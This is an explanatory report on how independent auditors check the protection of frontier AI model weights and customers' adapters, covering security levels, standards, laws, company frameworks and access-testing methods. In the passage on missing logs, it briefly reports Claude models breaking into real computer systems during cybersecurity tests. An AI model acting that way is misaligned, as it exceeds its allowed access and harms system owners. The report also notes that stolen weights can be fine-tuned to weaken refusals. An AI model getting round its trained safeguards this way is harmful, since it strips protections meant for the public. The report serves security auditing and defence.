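# Auditing frontier AI models for security and for leaks of customers' models

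## What a model security audit has to establish

A model security audit is an independent examination of how well an organisation protects an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and of whether anyone has already stolen, leaked or altered it. Most of these models are large systems that produce text, images or computer code, and the most capable are called frontier models. Training one can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and many developers sell the model's output over the internet while keeping the model itself on machines they control. A smaller company faces the same security questions as a customer when it uploads its own model to a rented computing service, or pays such a service to train one on its data.

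Third-party auditing in this field is at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. The paper includes information security among the four kinds of risk an audit should cover, with the theft of a model or of user data as an example. It also notes that most outside assessment today relies on public information and on products anyone can use. Such evidence is a poor basis for questions about theft, because copying a model doesn't change how the product behaves.

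### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

An AI model of this kind is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Training adjusts the numbers until the calculation gives useful results, and the final numbers are the model's weights. Strictly speaking, only the numbers that multiply a quantity are weights, and those that add to it are biases, but RAND, an American research organisation, counts both as weights in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The weights are stored in one or more files, which take up terabytes for a frontier model.

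Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they lose hours of work rather than weeks if a run crashes. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so an auditor who asks only about the released version will overlook other files worth stealing.

Anyone with a model's finished weights can keep training them on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as a law firm's contracts. This produces a fine-tuned model, usually as large as the original. An adapter achieves a similar effect with far fewer numbers. The trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra set that modifies their effect. In the common "low-rank" design, the adapter stores the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16,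 the thin grids measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and together hold 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many.

RAND assumes that the large size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. An adapter, however, may be small enough to pass unnoticed among ordinary files. An adapter is useless without its base model, but many customers adapt models whose weights anyone can download, so the adapter is the only secret part.

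### Why a copy of the weights escapes the developer's safeguards

Many of a developer's safeguards are outside the model, including user accounts, filters on questions and answers, usage logs, and staff who ban abusers. They run on the developer's servers, so a copy on someone else's machine has none of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that limits on content and use are often in the weights or in closely tied layers. A stolen copy keeps those limits, but the thief can train it further, which can weaken its trained tendency to refuse requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stolen weights as carrying the risks of openly published ones, possibly with no mitigations at all.

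Using a stolen model is also cheap compared with making one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using 2024 figures, it puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how the weights fit together in the calculation), and might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot recover the copy or disable it the way it could cancel a stolen password.

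Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an adversary can use stolen model weights immediately, whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But a technique can help build many later models, and someone can leak it in a conversation. An audit that accounts for every copy of the weights may therefore miss the loss of the methods used to train them.

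A leak is any copying of a model to someone not entitled to it, whether through theft, an insider's act or a mistake. A compromise is unauthorised access to a model or to the systems that hold it, whether or not the intruder copied or changed anything. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a compromise can be confirmed before its consequences are known. The company, which runs a large public library of models, confirmed that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, and was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

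### Developer, host, customer and auditor

These audits involve four parties. The developer trains a model. The host is the company whose machines store or run a model for a customer. The customer uploads a model or adapter to those machines, or has the host fine-tune one there. The auditor checks what the others claim. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a developer fine-tunes its own model for a customer and hosts the result.

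Weights also move between settings. RAND considers five: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public service, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. In the last, the developer's weights are stored on machines that someone else administers.

These roles determine who holds the evidence. A host has access logs that its customers cannot see. A customer has the original file but often cannot inspect the host's copy to compare the two. The auditor starts with neither the logs nor the file and depends on others for access, and each new person with access is another route by which a model could leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as showing certain material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement.

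### Five claims an audit might verify

"The model is secure" can mean at least five things:

- The defences exist and work.
- Nobody has stolen the developer's model.
- No customer's model has leaked.
- Nobody has altered the model.
- The model now running is the one the developer or customer supplied.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between security, which protects AI components from unauthorised access, use or tampering, and verification, the ability to check claims about them. It lists preventing model theft, verifying model properties and making audits verifiable as separate open problems, and progress on one does not automatically lead to progress on the others.

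An auditor can check that defences exist by reading the access policy and inspecting the settings. To check that they work, testers have to try to reach the weights and copy them out, and record how far they got and whether anyone noticed. The result holds only for the date of the test, the routes the testers tried and attackers no more skilled than the testers. RAND lists 38 routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Guarding one server well also does little good if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded one.

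Good defences today do not rule out an earlier theft of the model. To establish whether one occurred, the auditor would need to know where every copy has been since the first checkpoint, who read it, what left the network, and whether the machines show traces of an intruder. Evidence can also come from outside the developer, if a suspect model held by someone else turns out to be a copy. One confirmed stolen copy proves theft, but no single observation can rule it out. The logs the auditor relies on may have gaps, or an intruder may have been able to edit them.

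An audit of a customer's model also has to establish what happened in the past, but the evidence belongs to the host. It includes storage records, a list of staff who could open the customer's files, and tests of tenant isolation, the separation that keeps one customer of a shared service from reaching another's files and programs. The evidence has to be about the particular customer, because a host may protect its own models well and still lose a customer's adapter from a less guarded system. A general certificate for the host would not show which customers had lost theirs.

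To determine whether a model has been altered, an auditor needs a trustworthy reference from before the suspected change. This is usually a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. The auditor compares the present hash with the old one and checks any difference against the record of authorised updates. This method fails if a saboteur acted during training, before anyone computed the reference. A matching hash then shows only that the corrupted file has not changed since, so the auditor has to examine the training records and the model's behaviour.

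An intact model file doesn't prove that the server is running that model. A host could load an older checkpoint, a compressed version that costs less to run, or a different model while the correct file stays in storage. An auditor therefore needs evidence from the running system, such as a comparison of its outputs with those of a trusted copy, or a signed record from the hardware of what it has loaded. A customer may care about this even if it isn't worried about theft, because it has paid for a particular model.

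### RAND's five security levels

An auditor who concludes that defences work has to name the attacker they work against. The most widely used terms for this come from RAND's scale, which runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions. The budgets in these definitions are upper limits for a single operation.

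| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Approximate effort | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
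| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

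The step from SL2 to SL3 matters more than its place in the table suggests, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 and still have an employee who can steal the weights.

The definitions are also less exact than their dollar figures make them look. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, points out that "likely" has no probability attached. This matters when attackers can try repeatedly. For example, defences with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt would stop all ten of ten independent attempts only about 35% of the time. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount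 more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, though not all against one target.

RAND pairs each definition with a benchmark, a list of controls that it drew up after interviewing about thirty experts and estimates to be the minimum for the level. RAND says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor can find every listed control in place and still have reason to doubt that the company would stop the attackers that level describes. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder SL5 attackers. An audit verdict at the highest levels is therefore open to the same dispute. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable for the time being, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out early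 requirements meant to keep it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

The scale concerns the theft of weights. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity is important but leaves it outside the study, so an SL3 rating does not directly show whether someone has altered the model or whether the right one is running.

### Why "no leak was found" is weaker than "no leak occurred"

An auditor looking for past theft will usually report finding no leak. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely a leak was to begin with and how likely the audit was to catch one. The following figures are illustrative, not measured.

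Suppose that a leak had a 5% probability before the audit, that the audit catches 60% of leaks, and that it never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 companies in this position, 50 on average would have had a leak. The audit would catch 30 of those leaks and miss 20. The 950 companies without a leak would also get a clean result, so 20 of the 970 companies with clean results would have had a leak. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a leak from 5% to about 2%.

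In general, with *p* for the prior probability, *d* for the share of leaks the audit detects and *f* for its false-positive rate (how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong), the probability of a leak after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The detection rate *d* mostly determines how much a clean result lowers the probability of a leak. With *d* at 90%, the remaining probability falls to about 0.5%. With *d* at 10%, it stays at 4.5%, barely below its starting value. False alarms have little effect on the value of a clean result, but they make an alarm less reliable. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the audit would flag 95 innocent companies along with 30 that had a leak, so only about one alarm in four would be real.

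A single detection rate also doesn't show which kinds of thieves the audit tends to miss. Suppose ordinary criminals caused 30 of the 50 leaks and state agencies caused the other 20, and the audit catches 27 of the criminal leaks but only 3 of the state ones. The overall rate is still 60%. After a clean result, the probability of a theft by criminals falls from 3% to about 0.3%, but the probability of a theft by a state falls only from 2% to 1.75%. A company that worries mainly about states has learned very little. Repeating the audit helps only if the second one looks at different evidence, since two auditors who read the same incomplete logs will tend to miss the same leaks.

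Clean findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence a conclusion deserves. For example, 林 reported in *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) that the first notice from Fireworks AI, a model host, about an October break-in mentioned no detected access to customers' models, but its November update confirmed access to some customers' incomplete weights. The first search may have missed the access, or a second intrusion on 24 October may have come after that search. In either case, a customer still relying on the first notice in November would have been wrong.

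### The public record of thefts from developers

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's own weights appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026. But RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two accounts are compatible because a leak can also come from someone who had permission to hold the weights.

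The absence of confirmed thefts is itself a clean result from a search with an unknown detection rate, which is probably low for the most capable attackers. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who keep hidden access to a network) go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A count of detected operations will therefore be too low, especially for the strongest attackers. An auditor cannot use a public count of zero to set the prior probability in a calculation like the one above.

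## The standards and laws an auditor measures against

An auditor can judge whether a company's defences are adequate by comparing them with technical standards, general security certificates, laws, and AI companies' own published commitments. These criteria differ considerably in what they require for model weights and in whether anyone outside the company checks compliance. Hardly any deal directly with customers' models.

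### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains the most detailed criteria for protecting model weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the leading developers, released it as a preliminary draft in March 2026. It is an overlay on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls in the catalogue are general instructions with blanks. One, for example, requires an organisation to run exfiltration tests at a frequency that the organisation defines. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular setting. The June 2026 update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in 10 families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management.

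The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would take. The task force chose controls that need years of preparation, such as constructing buildings and getting security features designed into chips, and expects later versions to cover most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A company that met all 43 would therefore not have shown that it was at SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, puts current best practice at frontier developers below that level. For now, an auditor could use the standard only to measure how far a company still has to go.

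Much of the standard concerns "weight enclaves". An enclave is an isolated part of a network, inside a single building, that holds the most sensitive models and only the software they need. The larger network around it has no connection to the outside world.

To limit exfiltration from an enclave, control SC-7(10) requires the company to install hardware that caps how fast data can leave, so that copying out the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. An auditor would find the device, measure its maximum rate, look for cables or ports that bypass it, and check the company's calculation of how long the copying would take. At one million bits per second, for example, a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days to copy out, while a 100-megabyte adapter would take about 13 minutes. The task force acknowledges that the control depends on the model being much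 larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it has not yet settled on specific caps. NIST leaves the frequency of exfiltration tests blank and the task force hasn't filled it in, so the auditor has to judge whether the company's own choice is reasonable.

Control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve each sensitive action on a list the company chooses. For operations on weights, at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of the standard's five staff clearances. An action missing from the list may be harder to spot than a broken approval system, so an auditor would search the system itself for every command that can read, copy, move or decrypt the weights, and try each one from a single account. The auditor would also sample past approvals from the logs and check that they came from two different people rather than one person with two accounts. Emergency accounts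 need the same test, because companies often exempt them from normal approvals.

Under control CM-7(5), an enclave runs only software on an approved list. Each program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The control also bans interactive coding inside the enclave. An auditor could try to run an unsigned program and a slightly altered signed one, and compare the programs running in the enclave with the list. The auditor should also ask who can use the signing key, since anyone who can use it can approve their own program. These tests would not detect what the standard calls a composition attack, in which an intruder combines permitted operations to get data out of the enclave.

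The standard does not require an outside auditor. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredits its secure facilities, and the task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The standard protects "covered models", which are frontier models that pass a capability threshold the company sets. A customer's adapter would qualify only if the company chose to include it.

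NIST is developing its own overlays for AI systems. Organisations will be free to choose which suggestions to adopt, if any, so the overlays will not oblige anyone to have an audit either.

### What general security certificates leave out

Companies that sell computing services already undergo more general security audits and often offer the results to customers who ask about security. Three kinds of audit are common.

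A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's assessment of a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it is much more useful for establishing what happened to a model during that time.

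ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to assess its risks, select controls, justify any it leaves out and review the results. An outside certification body audits the company's security management system, typically issues a three-year certificate, and returns each year for a smaller check. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to the management of AI, including responsibilities, data and effects on people. It covers responsible development and use in general, and a company could manage these well and still fail to protect its model weights properly.

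None of these sets a specific rule for weights, such as who may copy a checkpoint or how fast data may leave the machines that hold it. They also don't specify which attackers the defences should stop, so a certificate does not translate into a level on RAND's scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed to secure AI training, though it judged them effective in the environments they were made for. Passwords, software updates and staff departures matter to an AI company as much as to any other, and a general audit covers them reasonably well.

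A company chooses which systems a certificate covers, so the certificate's scope can matter more than which standard it names. The company might include its offices and sales software but leave out the training cluster. For a customer's model, the relevant report is the host's, and it has to cover the storage and fine-tuning systems that handle the customer's files.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has tried to extend this kind of audit to AI with its AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has separate auditing guidelines for different roles, and companies that train models are covered by the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). An auditor following these guidelines uses the general certificates as a starting point, obtaining any SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports, confirming that they cover the training environments,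 data pipelines and deployment systems, and checking whether the company fixed earlier findings.

The guidelines also tell the auditor to obtain a complete inventory of the models a company developed or modified during the audit period, including fine-tuned ones, and compare it with the logs of training jobs, the stores of model designs and the deployment systems. A model that appears in the training logs but not in the inventory may be unguarded. The auditor then checks whether the company signs its weights and checkpoints, tracks versions and validates the files before deployment. These measures help show whether someone has altered a model, but signing doesn't make a file harder to copy. The auditor also checks whether the company has measures to prevent theft through the interface that customers use, but the guidelines don't specify how strong those measures should be.

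The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers organisations that buy AI services. It tells auditors to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on the provider's audits. The customer should write audit requirements into its contracts, keep and review logs of its own use, and ask vendors for evidence that they have fixed known problems. This is sensible advice, but it gives the customer no power to make a host open its access logs, so the customer has to negotiate for that access before signing the contract.

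The matrix defines an AI customer as one that consumes AI services and a model provider as one that develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones. A customer that owns a model partly fits both definitions. For example, a law firm that trains an adapter on a host's machines is using the host's service and also training a model. Its auditor would need the inventory and signing checks from the provider guidelines as well as the contract checks from the customer guidelines.

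### Disclosure laws in California and New York

A standard or certificate is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, and two of them rely on disclosure.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably refers to weights the developer has not published, even if it already sells access to the model. The law sets no minimum standard for this security. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but this does not require it to commission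 a security audit.

The law reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, but only if the event results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied the weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

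New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align the act with California's law, effective 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee compliance.

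The final RAISE Act does not require an annual independent audit, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, though it keeps a rule that developers report incidents within 72 hours. Some descriptions of the act do list an audit, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

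### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. The audits begin in 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

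Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks. One item in that section is the security of unreleased weights, which it covers in nearly the same words as California's law. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.

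The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and it may redact the cybersecurity details that an outside expert would most want to see.

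The Illinois bill has the same gap in breach reporting as California's law. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but a theft of weights on its own counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The annual audit might uncover a theft that the developer didn't have to report, although the bill doesn't specifically require the auditor to look for one.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one on a state registry of auditors. The registry must exist by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". This is an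 assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the new laws limit who may do this work but don't oblige frontier developers to commission it. A security audit that a company orders for its own reasons seems to fall outside the definition.

None of the three states' frontier laws specifically protects customers' models. The Illinois bill defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its framework duties apply to the developer's own frontier models. A host that stores thousands of customers' adapters but has never trained a frontier model has no duties under the bill.

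### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The act doesn't define "adequate" or require these providers to hire an independent security auditor. However, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it.

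The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives an auditor more to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A company that follows the code has to say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It also has to adopt the safeguards the code lists or others that achieve the same aims. The listed safeguards include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption of stored copies, and restrictions on staff access. An auditor could look for copies missing from the register, as with the Cloud Security Alliance's model inventory.

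The code also deals with theft more directly than the American laws do. A company must send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was injured. The code calls for independent evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities, with some exceptions, and treats external security reviews as one way to gain confidence in the defences. Unlike Illinois, it does not require an annual security audit.

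| Law or code | Security of weights | Reporting a theft of weights | Independent security audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a description of the company's practices | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same framework duty as California | Within 72 hours, if it is a critical safety incident | Not required |
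| Illinois act | Publish and follow a description of the company's practices | Within 72 hours, if it causes death or injury | Required every year from 2028, as part of a wider compliance audit |
| EU AI Act | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Without undue delay, if it is a serious incident | Not required, though the Commission can evaluate models |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Adopt listed safeguards or equivalents | Within five days, if the breach is serious | External reviews encouraged, with no fixed annual audit |

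Of these, only the Illinois act makes a yearly audit by an independent third party compulsory, and that audit has not yet begun.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that calls for stronger security as models become more dangerous. These commitments carry some legal weight because the state laws require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. An auditor has to establish which edition applied on the dates under review. The commitments described here come from the 2025 editions, and later editions may differ.

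Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 sets out a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations or sophisticated insiders. For outside verification, Anthropic expects independent checks of its threat model, an audit of a sample of its controls, and periodic tests by expert attackers. The findings go to the company's management.

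OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 takes a similar approach to models that reach its "High" capability threshold. The framework's security controls include regular third-party audits, and public summaries of the findings are expected. It describes the defences in general terms, such as several layers of protection and tightly limited access, and does not tie them to a level on RAND's scale.

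Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 does use that scale. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for substantial help with cyberattacks to higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. This gives an auditor a more definite target than the other two documents. However, SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, and the framework makes no comparable commitment to independent security audits.

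All three frameworks base security on how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. This makes sense for public safety, but gives a company no reason to guard a customer's adapter if its value is purely commercial. A customer would have to look for protection in its contract.

### Mandatory audits and the paperwork objection

One argument for making audits compulsory is that a company that publishes its security practices chooses what to describe, and readers cannot see whether its staff follow them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Another argument is that when audits are voluntary, a developer that chooses a thorough audit has to pay for it and may have to admit to embarrassing findings, while a rival can avoid both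 by not being audited. A rule that applies to every large developer removes that advantage.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is helpful on independence but less so on criteria, because accountants measure a company against detailed rules that it did not write. In Illinois, the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer that promised only to keep out ordinary criminals could pass, while one with much better defences could fail because it had promised to resist attacks by national governments. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, but their promises must be public, so customers and critics can object.

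Stricter criteria from the government would reduce this problem but create others. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor laws on the grounds that the state would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

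A more basic objection is that companies can satisfy checklists with paperwork. The first item in the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for model providers covers whether the company has an audit policy, tracks its versions and has a senior executive's approval for it. An auditor could confirm all of this without learning whether a junior engineer can copy the weights to a laptop. Producing these documents may also take time that staff could have spent preventing such copying.

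This objection is weaker against criteria that require a test. For example, control SR-5(2) in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the company to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to verify that they keep the host computer out of protected memory and reject unsigned code. But the standard does not specify the sample size, so a company could test too few chips to reliably detect tampering. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips in a large delivery, a random sample of 100 would contain none of the altered ones about 37% of the time, so even a perfect test would miss the tampering. With a sample of 300, the figure would fall to about 5%.

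The engrossed Illinois bill leaves it unclear whether the auditor must try to reach the model's weights. It gives the auditor access to materials and calls for an assessment of internal controls, but doesn't mention such an attempt. It does require the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and this could include attack tests if the profession comes to regard them as a normal part of a security audit.

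## How auditors examine and test a company's defences

An auditor can only test a claim that is specific enough to be proved false. "Our models are secure" is too vague, but "only named staff can read the weights" is false if anyone else can open the file. Checking even this narrow claim takes several kinds of evidence, because a company's policy may restrict access to named staff while its computer settings give other people access.

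### Testing one claim about access

The auditor starts with the written policy, which should state who may read the weights, who can grant that access, and how soon people lose it after changing jobs. Some terms may need clarifying before anyone can test the policy. "Weights" might not include checkpoints or fine-tuned versions, and "staff" leaves out the automated accounts that backup programs and training jobs use to log in. Anyone who controls such an account can read whatever it can read. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports having reduced the "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customers' data, but it gives no figures. An auditor would ask for the lists of accounts from before and after the change.

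The auditor also needs a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights. The company's own list includes only the copies that someone remembered, so the auditor can check it against storage bills, backup schedules and records of training jobs, and can scan the network for very large files. Adapters are too small to find this way, so the auditor has to search for their file formats instead.

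For each place on the list, the auditor exports the access settings and works out who can read the file in practice. People often get access indirectly. Suppose the policy names 12 people, but the settings give access to those 12 and to a group called "infrastructure", which contains 30 other engineers and a second group of nine contractors. Then 51 people can read the weights, and the total is higher if administrators can add themselves to a group.

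Auditors check the access settings to see who can read the weights now, and the logs to see who has read them. They often check a random sample of log entries, which is a poor way to find rare violations. Suppose the log records 200,000 reads in a year, 20 of them by people who were not on the list of approved readers. A random sample of 500 entries would miss all 20 about 95% of the time. A better method is to have a program compare the account on every entry with the list, and to use samples only for questions that need judgement. The auditor might pick 50 reads by approved engineers, including some at odd hours, and ask for the work request that explains each one.

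An auditor should establish which logs ought to exist before reading any of them, because missing logs can hide incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, 2026). One simple check for missing logs is to have an approved engineer open a harmless test file on each system at a known time, then see whether the log recorded it.

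Interviews help the auditor find things that the settings and logs don't show. Engineers may know that a colleague keeps a checkpoint on a spare machine for debugging, or that a team shares one account because approvals take too long. The auditor should interview the people who do the work as well as their managers, then check their answers against the systems, because people can be mistaken about who has access.

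The auditor then tries to break the rule. With the company's permission, a tester logs in as an ordinary employee who isn't on the list and tries to read a decoy file that has the same protections as the weights. With a decoy, a successful test doesn't expose the real model. The tester might open the file directly, restore it from a backup, submit a training job that runs under an automated account, or ask the help desk to be added to the right group. The auditor records whether each attempt worked. The auditor also records whether it set off an alarm and how long someone took to respond, because a thief who is blocked but goes unnoticed can keep trying.

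If the training job worked, the company removes the automated account's permission, and the tester repeats the attempt and some close variations. *AI Security Priorities* suggests setting deadlines by severity, such as two weeks to fix urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by retesting. Another test a month or two later is worthwhile, because an engineer may have restored the old permission to get a broken job running again.

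The auditor's report should give numbers as well as a verdict. If it records that 51 people and four automated accounts could read the weights on 3 March, the next auditor can check whether those numbers have gone up or down.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Time and access limit how much of this an auditor can do. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how certain an audit's conclusion is rather than how good the company's defences are. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor.

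| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a small amount of internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
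| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

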